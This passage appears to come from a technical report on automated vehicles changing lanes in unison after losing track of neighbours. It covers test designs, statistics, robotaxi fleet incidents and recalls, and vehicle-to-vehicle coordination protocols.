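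Suppose the cars drive at 90 km/h with 25-metre gaps, and each starts braking half a second after the car in front. The reference car brakes at 6 m/s², car A at 7.5 m/s² and car B at 5 m/s². The reference car can stop safely behind A, and B can stop safely behind the reference car. Each car is also safe behind a copy of itself, so A and B both pass these checks. But if B follows A, it needs 75 metres to stop and has only about 67, so it hits A.

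Li and colleagues derive a stricter rule that prevents this. A new car may brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car. It must also stop in no more distance than the slowest-stopping reference car, unless it could stop safely behind the hardest-braking car allowed. The rule excludes both A and B. Developers can check whether a new car meets the rule by driving it only with the reference cars, provided they measure the gaps and don't just record collisions.

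Their other case shows that testing a design with copies of itself may reveal little about how it works with other designs. Simulated warehouse robots move across a grid and stop when another robot is in certain nearby cells. Each design specifies which of eight cells make a robot stop, which gives 256 designs. Only 38 worked with copies of themselves, meaning that the robots reached their goals in time without colliding. The largest group of designs that all worked together contained just five. Robots designed to give way to those on their left inevitably collided with robots designed to give way to those on their right.

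Two cars on either side of an open lane could clash in the same way if their developers chose opposite conventions about which side goes first.

Cars running different planning software may be less likely to choose the same lane at the same moment, but when they do, they may also be less able to settle which car goes first.

### A test that could reveal herding

A suitable test would delete the same vehicles from every planner's input at the same moment, partway through a drive, and count the lane changes that follow. None of these teams ran such a test. The merging experiment with false observations came closest, but it never made a neighbouring vehicle disappear.

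The deleted vehicles should stay on the simulated road in some runs, to represent sensor or radio failures, and leave it in others, to represent real departures. The twelve cars should remain in each other's inputs throughout, so that each has a fair chance to detect the others and turn back.

Waymo's 9-second scenes are probably too short to show a full lane change after a dropout. If vehicles dropped out after 3 seconds, only 6 seconds would remain, and most of the systems that Mattas and colleagues tested needed longer than that to change lanes.

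The tester would also need comparison runs, because drivers who share a road often have similar reasons to change lanes.

| Run | Who loses the vehicles | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | Nobody | Count ordinary lane changes |
| Single | One car at a time | Find how likely each car is to move by itself |
| Staggered | All twelve, spread over 10 seconds | Check whether cars hold back when they have time to notice each other |
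| Simultaneous | All twelve at once | Test for herding |

If many more cars moved into the middle lane at once in the simultaneous runs than in the staggered runs, the shared timing would be the cause. The tester should record how many cars start to move in the first second, how many complete the lane change, how many turn back, and how many collide or leave the road. The last count matters because a learned policy might respond to the dropout by driving badly instead of changing lanes.

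### Measuring how closely the choices match

The number of cars that move will vary between runs, and the size of that variation shows how closely their choices are linked. Suppose each of *N* cars moves with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two cars' choices is *r*. At *r* = 0 the choices are unrelated, and at *r* = 1 the cars always make the same choice. The variance of the number that move is

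$$N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\,r\big]$$

For twelve cars and *p* = 1/3, four cars move on average, whatever the correlation *r*. The standard deviation of the number that move is 1.6 at *r* = 0, as in the earlier example of random lane choice, and 4.2 at *r* = 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 makes extreme outcomes far more common. The cars would have this correlation if, for example, they all followed one shared random draw in half the runs and drew separately in the other half. All twelve would then move in about one run in six, instead of one in 530,000.

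The tester can solve the formula for *r* using the counts. They should repeat each scene many times with small changes in the starting positions and speeds, then calculate the variance separately for each scene. Some scenes offer a more attractive gap than others, so pooling them would make the cars' choices appear correlated even if every car decided independently. The formula also assumes that all the cars are equally likely to move, which the tester should first check using the single-car runs.

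Variance alone can miss the worst case. If all twelve cars move in every run, the variance in the number that move is zero. It is also zero if the cars coordinate perfectly and exactly four move every time. The average distinguishes the two cases, since it is twelve in the first and four in the second, so the tester needs to report both figures.

The same formula roughly shows how much a mix of software could help. The table assumes *p* is still 1/3 and the correlation between cars with the same software is 0.5. The last two columns show the standard deviation for two possible correlations between cars with different software.

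| Software versions | Cars per version | Correlation of 0 between versions | Correlation of 0.3 between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Even two planner versions reduce the variation noticeably if they respond independently. But twelve versions help less than two independent ones if they all score the empty lane highly, as the MOBIL planners with different politeness settings did.

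Some evidence suggests that separately trained versions of a model might respond differently. Jost and colleagues trained the same forecasting model five times, changing only the random starting point, and checked which neighbours improved each version's forecasts. One trained model gave consistent results when they ran it repeatedly, but the five versions agreed with each other little more than chance would predict.

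This suggests that separately trained versions of a model could respond differently to the same dropout. But Jost and colleagues measured how much each neighbour helped a forecast, not whether a car changed lanes. Five models could differ in how much every neighbour helps their forecasts and still all choose an empty lane beside slow traffic. The proposed test would measure lane changes directly by comparing twelve copies of one trained model with twelve separately trained versions in the same scenes.

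## Fleet outages on public roads

Robotaxis have stopped in large numbers on public roads at least twice, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. In both cities, other vehicles could still detect the stopped cars, and no published account describes the remaining automated cars moving into one lane together. In the most similar incidents, several Waymo cars drove into closed roads or lanes, but the published details don't show that any of them did so at the same moment.

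### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at around 9 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Police said a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction" affecting more than 100 cars, and that nobody was injured. Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, reported that the cause was still under investigation.

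One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger got out. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

A more detailed explanation appeared 100 days later in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It differs from the first reports in several ways:

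| | First reports, citing police | Article of 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped | At least 100 | About 80 to 100 |
| Cause | System malfunction, not explained | Lost connection to the company's cloud servers |
| Why the cars stopped where they were | Not explained | A fallback that stops the car in place |
| Collisions | None mentioned, no injuries | Several rear-end collisions |

The fallback in the right-hand column is a minimal risk manoeuvre, the action an automated vehicle takes when it can't continue normally. Some vehicles pull over instead of stopping in their lane. The two accounts of harm are compatible, because a rear-end collision can damage cars without injuring anyone. The lost connection is a plausible cause, but the July article gives no source for it or for the collisions, and no official finding on the cause appears to be public.

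If that explanation is right, the fault stopped the cars it affected, so only robotaxis that kept their connection could have all moved into an open lane. Baidu operates hundreds of cars in Wuhan, so many may still have been driving, but none of these accounts describes what they did. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu also lists the event only as vehicles stopped in traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut

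On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm its decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but that the outage caused a spike in these requests. This created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

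Waymo says that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. A simple queue shows how it could work in those but fall behind in a larger one, using invented numbers because Waymo did not publish its own. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars normally send 60. If an outage raises requests to 95 a minute, the staff can still keep up. If requests rise to 130 a minute for 20 minutes, a backlog of 600 builds up, and a car that joins at the end waits 6 minutes for an answer. Even if requests then fall back to 60 a minute, the backlog takes another 15 minutes to clear.

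A delay for one car could delay many others, even if they reached their dark traffic signals at different times, because they all depended on the same remote staff. In Wuhan, the shared cause may have been a lost connection, which would affect every connected car much more directly.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which he thinks could be difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. For example, suppose car A can't leave an intersection because car B is in its way, and B is waiting for a remote employee. Answering A's request before B's wouldn't free either car, even if A's request came first.

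Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. The order to pull over was another shared trigger, since it made many cars look for parking at about the same time. No account mentions cars competing for the same space. Waymo also began giving all its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce requests, but an error in the outage information could affect many cars at once.

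The number of cars that stalled is still unknown. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to give the total or a timeline. The figure of 7,000 counts successful crossings, so it doesn't show how many cars stalled.

### Driving around a stopped robotaxi

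A car that stops in a live lane forces the vehicles behind it to brake or change lanes. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.4 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 113 metres to stop. Braking at 6 m/s² reduces this to about 72 metres.

Drivers further back may get less warning. Suppose a van changes lanes at the last moment and reveals a stopped robotaxi 50 metres ahead of the next car. With the same reaction time, that driver has only about 19 metres left to brake and would need to slow down at 13 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage. The driver must swerve or hit the robotaxi. This could explain the rear-end collisions mentioned in the July article, which gives no details of them.

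Moving around a stopped car can also cause a collision. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14585* (2026), a republished federal crash report, describes a Waymo parked in the left lane of a Houston street with its hazard lights on. A pickup truck towing a flatbed trailer moved from the left lane to the right, and the two vehicles collided. This was an isolated case, but a fleet outage leaves many stopped cars on the road at once.

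Vehicles that change lanes to avoid a stopped robotaxi are all responding to the same thing, like the cars in the twelve-car scene. But they reach the robotaxi one after another and can see why they need to move, and if it has stopped in a middle lane, they can pass it on either side. Their lane changes should therefore be more spread out than those of the twelve cars.

The road just beyond the stopped robotaxi is closer to that scene. The robotaxi holds back the traffic behind it, so the middle lane ahead is empty, and drivers passing on the left and right may both want to move into it. If cars pass every 2 seconds on each side, with no coordination between the sides, each car has an even chance of passing within half a second of a car on the other side. If both move in straight away, they could compete for the same space. Human drivers deal with this around broken-down cars, and no report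 from Wuhan describes such a conflict. Still, stopped vehicles could create an attractive open lane while remaining visible to other cars' sensors.

### Several Waymo cars in the same closed road

One evening in April 2024, six Waymo cars ended up on a closed road at a San Francisco motorway on-ramp. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), the first car pulled over into a coned-off area. It couldn't reroute because its only other path was the motorway, which Waymo's cars then used only with a human driver. A spokesperson said that other vehicles, both human-driven and automated, followed it in.

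This sounds like copying, but Waymo's cars also shared the ban on driverless motorway trips, so some might have made the same choice without a car to follow. Neither explanation involves a dropout. The article doesn't give the times the cars entered, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

Waymo reported larger groups in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix in one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes where construction was under way. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

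Waymo gives two possible reasons for the May events, and both could apply. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. Either way, cars running similar software repeatedly made the same mistake. A planner may also choose a closed lane because it can have few or no vehicles in it, but this is speculation, as Waymo doesn't say that the empty space influenced its cars.

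By 29 June, Waymo had updated the software on all its cars capable of driverless operation, aiming to make them better at recognising construction zones and have them slow down when they detected a possible one. But Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports eight more cases of cars entering closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, citing the company's next recall filing. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more cases followed on 9 November. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and was still working on a permanent fix when it announced the recall.

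On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, partly because three of them had entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Accounts differ on whether they entered together. An Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, describes a single incident on 5 November, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three entries "on separate occasions". Even a single incident could involve cars arriving minutes apart.

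The DMV's other reason was an incident on 6 November, when a single Waymo tried to pass police who were holding traffic back. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes, often to clear the road ahead for other work. The road beyond them may be empty because drivers are not supposed to use it.

### A police officer hidden from view

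Another collision shows more directly how a car can move because it has lost sight of something. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) recounts that the intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

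Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction when something temporarily hid the officer, according to Tiền Phong. This resembles a tracker deleting a vehicle that is still on the road, because the officer was still there and the instruction to stop still applied. The software may have kept tracking the officer's position and discarded only the instruction, but the published accounts aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

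Waymo identified this as the only collision linked to the problem and finished updating its cars on 6 November. Only one of its cars moved off when the officer disappeared from view, but if several had been waiting at that intersection, they might all have done so. The table compares this case with the others.

| Event | Waymo or Apollo Go cars | What they did | Did a dropout trigger it? | Did they act together? |
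|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, April 2024 | 6 | Entered a closed road | None reported | Others followed the first |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Unknown | Stopped or waited | No, traffic lights failed | Shared a backlog of requests |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | About 100 | Stopped in traffic | None reported | Probably a shared fault |
| Phoenix, 19 April 2026 | 5 | Entered construction zones | None reported | Times not published |
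| Hidden officer, May 2026 | 1 | Entered an intersection | Yes, an officer was hidden | Only one car |
| Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | 7 | Entered closed lanes | None reported | Times not published |
| Burlingame, November 2026 | 3 | Entered a construction zone | None reported | Accounts differ |

None of these cases matches the full failure. The case where a loss of view led to the wrong move involved only one car. In the cases with several cars in a closed road, nothing indicates that nearby vehicles had dropped out of the cars' input.

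### What the seven Bay Area entries could mean

The seven entries on 18 May are the largest group of moves into closed lanes in these records. But the recall filing doesn't include times or show whether all seven cars entered the same lane, or even the same construction zone.

Suppose they all passed the same closure and entered at random, independent moments over six hours. If *d* is a short interval and *T* is the full six hours, the chance that at least two entered within *d* of each other is

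$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6d}{T}\right)^7$$

The chance is about 11 per cent for an interval of one minute and about 0.2 per cent for one second. Two entries a minute apart would therefore be weak evidence that something had synchronised the cars. Entries a second apart would be much stronger evidence, unless the cars had already been travelling together.

Seven cars running the same software could also enter a closed lane over several hours without herding. Each would make the same mistake at the same cones, but the previous car could be well down the road by the time the next one arrived. The cars would seriously endanger workers, but they would not be competing for space.

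### Why crash reports could miss a mass lane change

Companies in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. For example, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company reported the crash five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). These reports help investigators study individual collisions, but they could easily miss a group of cars that nearly collided.

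Suppose ten of the twelve cars in the example start to change lanes and then turn back, while the other two touch. The crash report would describe the contact but might not mention the other ten cars. If all twelve turned back in time, there would be no crash to report. The eleven closed-lane cases in the autumn caused no collisions either, and they became public through the recall and the DMV's ban.

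The published reports also leave out details that would help connect related crashes. The Houston report and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14579* (2026), about a Waymo that hit debris and stopped in its lane in Mountain View, give the city, month and time of day, but not the exact day or street names, which are redacted. A researcher could look for several reports from one city at the same minute, but couldn't confirm from these details alone that the crashes happened on the same day or road.

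Recall filings can bring such cases together because they group events by defect. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025), Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two minor collisions in Arizona, which it linked to an error in predicting how a towed vehicle would move. But a company has to recognise the common cause first. If it classified one collision as a sensor fault and another as a bad lane change, it might never discover that both began with the same dropout.

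Public incident databases can combine separate events in one entry. OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) puts the spring events in Arizona and California in a single entry about the recall. This helps readers follow the recall, but makes the database a poor place to look for cars that acted within a second of each other.

To identify herding, investigators would need each car's position and the time it began to change lanes, preferably to a tenth of a second. They would also need the list of vehicles in each planner's input just before the lane change, to tell a dropout from a lane that really was empty. A fleet operator could search its own logs for this pattern even when nobody had reported a crash. But if the cars belonged to different companies, investigators would have to combine the companies' logs and align the clocks.

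## Sharing positions and intentions between vehicles

Investigators could combine the logs of several cars to find out whether they had changed lanes together. The cars could also exchange some of that information by radio while driving, early enough to act on it. Whether this would help the twelve cars depends on what they share, because a planner that receives only the positions of the other eleven cars still lacks information about where they are about to go.

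### Position, objects and intentions

The most basic message gives the sender's position and speed. ETSI's *Specification of Cooperative Awareness Basic Service* (2022) covers the European version, the cooperative awareness message. The American counterpart is the basic safety message, part of the J2735 message set from SAE International, an engineering standards body. In the twelve-car scene, these messages could let the other cars locate a middle-lane vehicle that their sensors had lost, as long as that vehicle's radio still worked.

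A car can also share data about the objects its sensors detect. ETSI's Collective Perception Service defines messages for this, and SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) describes who could take part, what data they could share and which applications could use it. One car with a working lidar could report a middle-lane vehicle to the other eleven, even if that vehicle had no radio. But the car could also pass on a mistake, such as the phantom obstacle that made Skynet brake.

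Messages about intended manoeuvres are the newest kind. ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) sorts cooperation into status-sharing, intent-sharing, agreement-seeking and prescriptive services. In intent-sharing, a car announces its plan, while in agreement-seeking, cars negotiate, for example over a lane change. A prescriptive service lets a sender with special permission, such as the police, direct other vehicles. Some of these terms come from an SAE document, which SAE updated as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025).

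ETSI's study is preparatory work for a standard, TS 103 561. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026), which implements these messages, still describes that standard as "ongoing". European standards are therefore least settled for manoeuvre coordination messages, which the twelve cars need most. In the United States, SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) already sets out protocols and message contents.

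### How shared information can increase herding

Sharing positions or detected objects without sharing intentions can make herding worse, because every car can learn of an empty lane at the same moment. If the twelve cars detect the empty lane with their own sensors, at different times over 10 seconds, only about two start changing lanes before the others can react. If all twelve receive a radio message about the lane within a tenth of a second, they can all start before any of them detects another car's move.

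Researchers described this problem for human drivers long before automated cars. In *Dynamic Network Models and Driver Information Systems*, Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi (1991) called it overreaction when so many drivers respond to a report of a clear road that they move the congestion there. They also described concentration, in which shared information makes drivers' choices more alike.

The congestion game can show when too many cars have been told about an empty lane. Suppose the middle lane really is empty and every car that hears about it moves there, with equal numbers coming from each side. As before, a car's cost is the number of cars in its lane.

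| Cars that hear about the lane and move | Average cost per car |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 |

Telling four cars lowers the average cost by a third. Telling eight cancels the benefit, and telling all twelve raises the average cost to twice the original, even though the message is true. One remedy is to forecast how drivers will respond and include that forecast in the message. For the twelve cars, this means including the other cars' intentions.

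Position messages also do little to help cars notice each other's lane changes sooner. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by more than a metre, far more than a car moves sideways in the first half second of a lane change. And a position message can't reveal a lane change that hasn't begun.

Cars that share only positions or sensor data can still learn to cooperate. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a motorway merge in which automated cars exchanged such data but had no information about each other's actions. Each car's reward combined its own success with that of others:

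$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\phi + r_{\text{others}}\sin\phi$$

At an angle *φ* of 0, a car plans only for its own benefit, and at 90 degrees only for the benefit of others. Giving weight to others gives a car a reason to slow down and let another merge, but it doesn't determine which four of twelve similar cars should take an empty lane. In the MOBIL example, more politeness even strengthened each car's incentive to move.

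Vehicles could instead share their preferences before acting. In *A Model for Multi-Agent Autonomy That Uses Opinion Dynamics*, Paine and Benjamin (2023) did this with eight robot boats in a two-hour test on the Charles River in Boston. The boats chose between searching for simulated algae blooms, taking samples and moving together to a new area. Each boat broadcast how strongly it favoured each option. If a neighbour favoured searching, a boat leaned towards sampling, and vice versa, so the boats divided the work. A preference for moving to a new area instead spread from boat to boat, so the group left together.

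Cars could use the first setting to choose lanes, so that the middle lane becomes less attractive as more neighbours favour it. The messages take only 3 to 12 bytes a second, because a boat sends one value per option regardless of group size. Paine and Benjamin report that the group's behaviour held up when boats dropped out. But the boats updated their preferences once a second, which was fast enough for searching a river but would be too slow for cars that may commit to a lane within half a second.

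### Claiming a gap

Cars can resolve the conflict more directly if each one claims a space and waits for an answer before moving into it. The protocol below is a simplified illustration, not the text of the ETSI or SAE documents.

1. A car that wants to change lanes broadcasts a claim. It gives the stretch of lane that the car wants, the start time, the expiry time and a random number. The stretch moves with the traffic and runs from the car's rear bumper to 25 metres ahead of its front bumper, which is one second of driving at 90 km/h. Cars already in the lane automatically hold the same stretch ahead of them.
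2. Each nearby car compares the claim with its own plan and its tracks. It confirms the claim, or objects if it detects a vehicle in that stretch or has a better claim to it.
3. If two claims overlap, the one with the lower number wins. Any car that has received both claims can work out the winner by itself.
4. After half a second, the car starts to move if every car whose reply it needs has confirmed. Otherwise it stays in its lane.
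5. The claim expires one second after the planned end of the lane change, so a car that breaks down or loses its radio can't reserve the space for long.

The random number matters because a permanent number would let the same car win every time. The half-second wait gives claims and replies time to arrive. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the delay on working V2X networks at 50 to 200 milliseconds. At the slow end of that range, the twelve-car scene would unfold like this:

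| Seconds after the dropout | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | All twelve cars send claims |
| 0.2 | The last claims arrive, and the cars compare numbers |
| 0.4 | The last replies arrive |
| 0.5 | The winners start to move |
| 3.5 | The winners finish their lane changes |
| 4.5 | The claims expire |

If each car on the left is level with one on the right, the claims overlap in six pairs. One car from each pair wins, and six cars enter the middle lane with their original spacing. Without the protocol, both cars in each pair would have headed for the same space.

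If the two rows are staggered by half a car spacing, each claim overlaps the one ahead and the one behind, which come from the other side. A car then has to beat two others, or one if it is at either end of the group. The average number of winners is

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 10 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 4.3$$

Some cars lose only to a car that also loses, so they can claim again.

Six cars in the middle lane can be safe but still too many, since an even split is four per lane. A further rule could limit the number by making a car withdraw if four successful claims for the lane have lower numbers than its own. This works only if every car receives every claim. With the spacing in the MOBIL example, the twelve cars stretch over about 270 metres, so radios with a shorter range would miss some claims.

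The protocol also helps protect vehicles that most planners have lost track of. Even if only one nearby car still tracks a middle-lane vehicle, its objection stops any claim to that vehicle's space. But a single false track can also block a lane change. If each of the other eleven cars has a 1 per cent chance of falsely tracking a vehicle in that space, a valid claim fails about 10 per cent of the time. If all twelve planners have lost track of a real vehicle, nobody objects, and the car that wins the claim steers towards it.

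### When the channel fails too

When planners depend on V2X, a radio failure can remove the middle-lane vehicles from their input and also keep vehicles' claims to the lane from getting through. The outcome then depends on how the protocol treats the absence of a claim.

Suppose first that a car treats silence as consent and each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost. The losing car in a pair moves by mistake if it receives neither the winner's claim nor the winner's objection. The objection doesn't arrive if it is lost or if the winner never received the losing car's claim. Mistaken moves happen in about 1.9 per cent of pairs, so the chance of at least one clash among the six pairs is about 11 per cent. Sending each claim three times reduces this to about 0.06 per cent if the losses are independent. Repetition doesn't help in a full outage because no copy arrives, so all twelve cars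 treat their claims as successful and start together half a second later.

Counting silence as an objection prevents this, because no car changes lanes during an outage. But it also blocks many safe lane changes when the radio loses only some messages. A car's claim must reach each neighbour, and each reply must come back. With the same loss rate, a car that needs three replies gets them all on the first attempt about 53 per cent of the time. If it needs eleven, that falls to 10 per cent. The protocol should therefore require replies only from cars that could reach the claimed space.

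The car also has to identify which vehicles have not replied. If a middle-lane vehicle has dropped out of the car's input, the car may not wait for that vehicle's reply. It could then receive confirmation from every vehicle on its list and still move into an occupied space.

ETSI points out that cars' ordinary position messages can also serve as an implicit acknowledgement of an agreement, because they show the cars carrying out the agreed manoeuvres. These messages can't confirm that a car received the agreement until it acts on it, and a radio outage blocks them too.

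Heavy traffic can also reduce communication without cutting it off, because radios use congestion control, which limits how much they send when many share a channel. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues found that congestion control can significantly affect manoeuvre coordination. A dropout on a crowded motorway might prompt many cars to send claims at once, when the channel has the least room for them.

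### Experiments with lost messages

Simulated robots have coped well with intermittent message loss. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) trained simulated round robots to reach their goals without colliding. Each robot observed only its nearest neighbour and received short messages from the others. They learned what to put in these messages using demonstrations from a planner that had information about every robot.

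During testing, Koirala and Campbell cut all incoming messages for 50, 75 or 95 per cent of the time steps. The robots had no warning of the cuts and had not trained with them. Each condition had 50 runs with four robots, or 200 robot trials. Success fell gradually as more messages were lost. In the runs they illustrate, all four robots reached their goals when messages were cut for 75 per cent of the steps, but only one did at 95 per cent.

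Without any communication, the method did much worse than its results with occasional messages would suggest. With four robots, it succeeded in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent for the full method. Occasional messages may be enough partly because each robot plans several steps ahead and continues its previous plan when messages stop. If the steps without messages occur at random, a robot at 75 per cent loss still receives messages in about one step in four, often enough to renew its plan. A lasting outage would be more like having no communication.

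The poor result without messages probably exaggerates the danger for cars, because cars normally detect more than one neighbour. Koirala and Campbell also ran the policy on four small physical robots, which swapped places successfully, but they tested lost messages only in simulation.

Continuing the previous plan would suit the twelve cars, because each car's plan just before the dropout was to stay in its lane. If they kept to that plan for a second or two instead of replanning, a short outage could end before any of them changed lanes.

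### Experiments with delays and fallbacks

Smith and colleagues tested delays on one-tenth-scale cars that shared data over Wi-Fi five times a second. The cars drove on a miniature three-lane motorway and a two-lane oval. The measured delay was only 10 to 20 milliseconds, so they trained the driving policies in simulation with longer and varying delays. They also added a safety filter, which changes a command that would bring the car too close to another vehicle or obstacle. The table gives collision counts on the three-lane track for the simpler of their two controllers.

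| Version | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and safety filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety filter without messages | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Messages without safety filter | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These counts are too small to show reliable differences, but simulation supports the view that the filter matters. In 50 test runs with a fixed delay of two time steps, the version with messages and a filter had 2 collisions, while the version without a filter had 42. An earlier method with a filter but no training on delays had 15. Messages also reduced how often the filter intervened, from 18.7 to 11.4 per cent.

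The filter may give less protection after a dropout because it gets its estimates of neighbouring cars from their messages. A car that stopped transmitting could disappear from both the filter and the planner. Smith and colleagues compared cars that always had messages with cars that never did, and did not test a channel that failed partway through.

Song, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DH-VLM*, built a system in which a large vision-language model (a neural network that processes images and text) runs on a roadside computer and sends guidance to a smaller model in the car. If all the data packets get lost or the delay exceeds 500 milliseconds, the car plans with its own model alone.

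The study also measured what happens when guidance arrives but is wrong. It tested two forms of guidance, written advice and a compressed version of the large model's internal state, and measured error as the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one over 5 seconds.

| Guidance from the roadside | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 m | 0.53% |
| Accurate, as text | 1.83 m | 0.17% |
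| Poor, as text | 5.66 m | 2.38% |
| Accurate, as internal state | 1.87 m | 0.19% |
| Poor, as internal state | 2.19 m | 0.56% |

Poor written advice made the collision rate more than four times as high as no advice. The internal-state version did less harm, because the car's model could combine the advice with its own observations. For the twelve cars, a false report that the middle lane is free could also be worse than no report, since it could reach all of them at once.

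The tests compared planned paths with recorded traffic, so no other car reacted to the plan. They don't show what happens when a whole group falls back together. If twelve cars lose the same roadside signal and use the same 500-millisecond limit, they all return to independent planning at the same moment. This would synchronise them just as a shared deletion limit in their trackers would. A safer fallback would keep each car in its lane until its planner had rechecked the surroundings.

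### Cars without a radio

Unconnected cars can neither claim a gap nor object to a claim. Suppose a share *c* of cars can take part, and the twelve cars again form six opposite pairs. The protocol settles a pair only if both cars are connected, so the share of pairs it can't settle is

$$1 - c^2$$

Two cars can share their positions and intentions only if both are connected. If half the cars are connected, 75 per cent of pairs include at least one car that isn't. If 90 per cent are connected, 19 per cent of pairs still do. In those pairs, a connected car would have to rely on its own sensors, as it does now.

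Unconnected cars also make it harder to treat silence as an objection, because a car that never had a radio would block every claim near it. The planner needs to distinguish such a car from one whose radio has just failed, for example by checking whether the silent car has sent messages before.

Connected cars can still help when only some vehicles take part. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Connectivity Enhanced Safe Neural Network Planner for Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic*, simulated one automated car changing lanes at about 108 km/h. Connected cars ahead in the target lane signalled that they would not brake harder than 0.5 m/s² unless they had to avoid a collision. An unconnected vehicle in front of them then braked suddenly. The planner began a lane change only if the car could return safely to its original lane in the worst case. If the situation worsened, the car could stay near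 the lane boundary or turn back.

The table gives the share of successful lane changes with three connected cars ahead.

| Sudden braking | Messages from cars ahead and behind | Messages from the car behind only | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 92.8% |
| 4 m/s² | 99.8% | 98.2% | 71.2% |
| 5 m/s² | 53.4% | 48.9% | 28.8% |

There were no collisions in these runs, so the messages mainly let the planner complete lane changes it would otherwise have abandoned. Most of the benefit came from connecting the car behind, which would then cooperate, whereas it might otherwise accelerate to close the gap.

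Liu and colleagues then made ten connected cars deviate at random from the intentions they had shared. There were no collisions when each car deviated in up to 20 per cent of control periods and the sudden braking stayed below 5 m/s². More frequent deviations and harder braking raised the risk. The experiment didn't test lost messages, and the cars deviated independently, whereas a common fault could make them all deviate at once. Only one car changed lanes, so the experiment also doesn't show what would happen if several cars claimed the same space.

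Vehicles that ignore the others are harder to plan around. When Koirala and Campbell made two robots head straight for their goals, ignoring the others, the success rate with four robots fell from 97 to 80 per cent, even though the robots could still exchange messages.

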